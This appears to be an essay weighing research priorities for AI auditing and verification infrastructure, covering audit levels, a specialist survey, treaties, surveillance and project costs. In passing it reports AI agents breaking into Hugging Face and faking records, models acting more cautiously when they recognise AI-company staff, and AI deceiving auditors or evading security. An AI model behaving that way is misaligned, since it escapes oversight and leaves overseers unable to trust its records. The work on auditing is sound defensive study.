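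Chaver calls the investigation relatively shallow and says it probably missed independent and non-public research. The numbers have probably risen since. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reported the founding of AVERI in January 2026. Brundage says AVERI plans pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a large auditor. Other groups have since begun building or attacking verification hardware.

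A small field is not automatically the best one to join. On the same shortlist, Chaver counted 5 to 15 people working on safe ways to use AI workers that might be untrustworthy, and only 1 to 5 working on preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without permission. If neglect were the only test, a researcher should choose one of those fields, especially after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Auditing overlaps somewhat with the second field, however, because a reliable record of computing and network traffic inside a company could reveal a runaway system as well as a hidden training run.

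### Domestic rules and international agreements

Some tools already serve both commercial auditing and international verification. Amodo, for instance, is using *DiFR*, a method for checking commercial services, in a pilot aimed at verification between the United States and China. Work on sampling rules and on attacks against the equipment would also be useful in both settings.

The requirements differ more for hardware. An enclave built on American chips could work well for an audit in Illinois but be useless to a Chinese inspector. Equipment that satisfies a hostile state would probably also satisfy a company's auditor, but it would be far more expensive than the audit requires.

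Brundage and colleagues say their analysis mostly assumes a developed Western country and does not address the cultural and political difficulties of auditing in China. A researcher who starts with domestic audits can expect some of the work to carry over to a treaty, but should decide early which parts a rival country would have to trust.

### Forecasts and the research portfolio

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues forecast when each higher level of audit could be ready. They expected AAL-2 in early to mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in protecting secrets and standardising methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but said both dates were uncertain and depended on significant investment beginning soon.

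By December 2026, developers had granted some of the access that AAL-2 requires, including staff interviews and months-long assessments. No published audit appears to have combined these with compute records and training logs. No company appears to have announced an AAL-3 pilot, so early 2027 now looks too optimistic for AAL-3. An AAL-3 audit runs for several years, and a pilot that began in January could at first show only that the equipment works. The date for AAL-4 looks even less likely, because Harack and colleagues thought states would need five years of serious effort.

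Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and frontier developers to fund six areas of research aimed at reaching these levels, though progress has been uneven.

| Research area | Purpose | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential evaluations at scale | Keep both the weights and the tests secret, even for large models | Evaluators have tested a small Gemini model this way |
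| Proofs of training | Limit how large an unaudited model could be | Prototypes exist, but none at frontier scale |
| Change detection | Signal when a system no longer matches the audited one | Amodo is building a pilot on one rack of servers |
| Attacks on verification tools | Find out whether a cheat can fake attestations or avoid monitoring | A government-funded team is attacking mechanisms at Lucid Computing's test site |
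| Fingerprints of models and systems | Detect changes from outside | Tests can catch many substitutions but may miss a switch to the previous release |
| Formal verification | Prove that audit software and hardware meet their specifications | Researchers have checked a protocol for attested training |

The portfolio also includes pilots, which Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to host. The pilots would test procedures that auditors can use today alongside newer technology, and the published results would cover failures as well as successes. Publishing failures matters most for proofs of training, because it is hard to predict from small experiments what will break on thousands of chips.

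Confidential evaluation has advanced furthest, perhaps because it protects developers as well as auditors. Developers have less to gain from a tool that finds undeclared training. Outside funding would therefore make the most difference to research on proofs of training, change detection and attacks on the auditing tools.

### A survey of 53 specialists

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) is the best available evidence on how specialists rank this work. Of the 515 researchers invited to rate areas of AI reliability and security between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 responded. They rated the importance and tractability of only the areas they knew, on a scale of 1 to 5. Importance meant that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. Tractability meant that an extra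 $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings to get a score for its promise.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.2 | 3 |
| Evaluation methods and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.4 | 14–15 |
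| Confidential computing | 4.57 | 3.43 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Data-centre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 14.2 | 7 |
| Hardware monitoring and verification | 3.57 | 3.50 | 12.5 | 6–7 |
| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12.0 | 4 |

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas involve better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Hardware monitoring ranked 49th of the 76 areas with enough ratings. Confidential computing, which includes enclaves, scored well on importance but lower on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a coordinated programme for it lasting two to five years and costing more than $10 million.

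Survey respondents rated evaluation methods 0.57 higher on importance than hardware monitoring, the equipment side of this field, but the samples are too small to establish which matters more. Respondents disagreed enough that the standard error of the difference is about 0.56, so it could easily be chance. Hardware monitoring was also among the ten areas with the most disagreement.

"Auditing mechanisms" was one of the 105 areas on the survey's original list, but it received too few ratings to be included in the results. The survey covered only technical work, and only 7 per cent of the respondents who gave their background named public policy or governance as their main expertise. They also answered before the incidents and laws of 2026. The results are decent evidence that $10 million would achieve more in evaluations than in confidential computing, but they provide very little evidence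 about audits as a whole.

### Would better evaluations matter more?

An auditor with perfect access still needs to know what a test result means, and evaluators themselves are unsure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that results are very difficult to generalize beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who led the work on open problems in technical AI governance, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a similar objection in its title.

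Models may also behave differently during a test. In August 2026, the research lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while changing who the models thought they were talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people they thought worked for an AI company. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models don't.

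Defenders of audit infrastructure can reply that much of it doesn't depend on evaluation science. An auditor can count chips, match weights or look for a hidden training run without knowing how to interpret a test for deception. Infrastructure could also improve the tests. Chiodo wants auditors to sample models' behavior when the models don't detect that they're being observed, and secure access to ordinary customer traffic would allow that. Steinhardt is less convinced, because random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen.

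Even without good evaluations, auditing infrastructure can help check claims about compute and undeclared models. It is less useful for checking that the model in use is the one that was tested, since confirming this matters little if the test was poor. A researcher who is equally good at both kinds of work should probably choose evaluations if the worry is what a known model might do, and infrastructure if the worry is what a developer might conceal.

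### Political will and false confidence

Politicians may not use better tools even if they have them. According to NPR, the White House accord was a sign that the government would not regulate for now. Nuclear testing provides a precedent. Diplomats completed a comprehensive test ban in 1996, and a worldwide network of sensors now monitors for explosions, but the treaty still isn't in force because several states, including the United States, haven't ratified it.

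An earlier nuclear treaty gives some support to the other side. In 1963, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which they left out partly because they couldn't agree on inspections. The governments wanted an agreement, but weak verification limited what it covered. Together, the two treaties suggest that verification tools can widen an agreement governments already want but won't make them want one.

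US chip export controls show that a policy with strong support can still fail on technical details. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States restricted exports of powerful chips in October 2022, and within months NVIDIA was selling Chinese customers a version just below the limit. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to stop companies from getting around the controls by renting chips through the cloud. Ready-made proposals can also help. A think tank promoted a way to verify where chips are, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned it, and Chaver reports that NVIDIA later developed it. But governments already wanted to control where chips went, and support is less certain for audits that might slow American companies down.

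Audits could also make companies look safer than they are. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by assessors they select. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors alongside employees is likely to lead to "cultural capture". A cryptographic certificate can add to the problem because it looks more conclusive than an auditor's opinion, even when it covers only one model and one test.

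Clear assurance levels would help if companies quote them honestly. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to share their results so that others can judge the quality of the work. AEF-1 is an easy step in that direction. Without it, NPR's readers would not have learned that SecureBio had only four days. Tool builders can help by listing on every certificate the systems it doesn't cover. None of this will help readers who look only at the headline, so the objection is a good reason to build the reporting standard together with the tool.

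### Will companies build the tools anyway?

Companies have commercial reasons to build some of this equipment. They want enclaves to protect their weights, and customers want proof that they are getting the model they paid for. Company staff are also better placed to fit new tools into existing systems. MATS Research found that frontier developers rely heavily on their own engineers to put safety methods into production, and that outsiders can't study this work.

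Companies have much less reason to pay for a tool that could expose their own undeclared training, or for a team that tries to break the tools they sell. Chaver also points out that today's customers may not demand protection strong enough to stop a state. Outside researchers would add most by working on checks that a developer might find inconvenient, and by writing specifications that company engineers can later implement. Such specifications have a precedent, since several frontier developers now refer in their safety policies to security levels from a report by the research organisation RAND.

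### Surveillance

A system that can identify every computing job in a data centre could help a government watch its citizens or a company spy on its customers. Respondents to the 2025 survey who discussed monitoring AI agents warned that it overlaps with surveillance and wanted it kept outside direct government control.

In the 2023 interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim says that cloud companies depend on not knowing what their customers do. Netflix, for instance, uses Amazon's servers even though the two compete in video streaming. But Heim thinks the cloud companies' billing records alone are very useful for oversight. He guessed at the time that fewer than 100 organisations in the world were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months.

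Limiting checks to very large users is a good answer for now because it exempts almost everyone. But the interview suggests that within a decade or two a home computer might train a model that once needed a supercomputer, and that tracking every such machine would be impractical and invasive. Chaver adds that tighter security could concentrate power. Designers can reduce these risks by having each check release only a verdict, but they can't stop a government from later demanding more. A law limiting what inspectors may collect is therefore as important as the design.

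### Will the hardware arrive too late?

New chips take years to design, and replacing the old ones takes years more. If AI becomes dangerous within two or three years, a feature planned for the next generation of chips may provide very little protection. Heim also warned that policymakers put too much faith in hardware, and advised them to use existing security mechanisms rather than invent new ones.

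The timing objection applies strongly to chip features but only weakly to much of the other auditing infrastructure. Auditors can start on compute accounts now, and engineers can add network taps to existing data centres. Researchers would also learn from these methods which features future chips need.

AI systems may become able to deceive auditors before the auditing equipment is ready. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected it would be at least a few months before AI could do this in a very sophisticated way. By July, OpenAI's agents were faking some of their records, though the known fakes were crude. Chaver acknowledges the argument that a truly superintelligent system would evade any security, so researchers should concentrate on making AI want the right things. If that is correct, audit tools are useful mainly before such a system exists, when they could reveal that a company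 was about to build one.

### Comparing projects

The costs and times in the table are rough judgements. "Low" means less than about $1 million, "medium" means $1 million to $10 million, and "high" means more than $10 million.

| Project | Claim it would help check | Main skills | Cost | Time to first use | Dependence on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards for sampling records and limiting unexplained compute | All four | Statistics, evaluation, law | Low | About a year | Low for a draft; high for a trial |
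| Tests that detect changes in a live service | The tested model is in use | Statistics, machine learning | Low | Months | Low |
| Attacks on enclaves, sensors and training records | All four | Offensive security, hardware | Low to medium | Months | Low for equipment on sale |
| Compute accounts for a complete cluster | Stated compute; no other large model | Accounting, data-centre engineering | Medium | About a year on a public computer | High at a developer |
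| Confidential tests of the largest models | The model was tested | Security, AI infrastructure | Medium | One to two years | High |
| Attested training across thousands of chips | Stated compute | Cryptography, large-scale training | High | Several years | Very high |
| Network taps and shared machines for repeating work | Stated compute; no other large model | Network and hardware engineering, security | High beyond a single rack | One to two years for a trial; longer for a treaty | High |
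| Verification features in new chips | Stated compute; no other large model | Chip design, security | High | Several years | High, mainly on chip makers |

The first three projects suit a small team. Change detection is probably the easiest to start, because anyone can send questions to a public service. Brundage and colleagues noted in January that little research had examined whether outsiders can reliably detect changes to system prompts or safety filters, and a few researchers could make progress within months. Studying attacks on equipment costs more but is still affordable. Eight AI chips at $30,000 each cost $240,000, and a team can rent them for much less.

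Standards may be the most urgent of the three because auditors will need them when Illinois audits begin in 2028. They also need little new technology, but their drafters would have to test them on real records or might set limits that no honest developer could meet.

A small team could begin compute accounting on a public supercomputer, whose operators have less to keep secret, and take the method to a developer later. Attested training and confidential tests of the largest models need a frontier laboratory from the start, because only the laboratory has the weights and enough chips, and its engineers would have to change systems that are already running. An outside group can write and attack the software, but it shouldn't spend years building a product for a developer that hasn't agreed to try it.

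Network taps fall between these groups. A hardware firm can set up a trial on one rack, and a laboratory or cloud company can test it in a working data centre. Two rival governments would then have to inspect each other's parts and agree on what counts as a violation. Chip makers are unlikely to redesign their products for verification unless a large customer or a government asks them to. A government can also require manufacturers and cloud companies to hand over records of who bought or rented chips, which a small team cannot get by writing better software.
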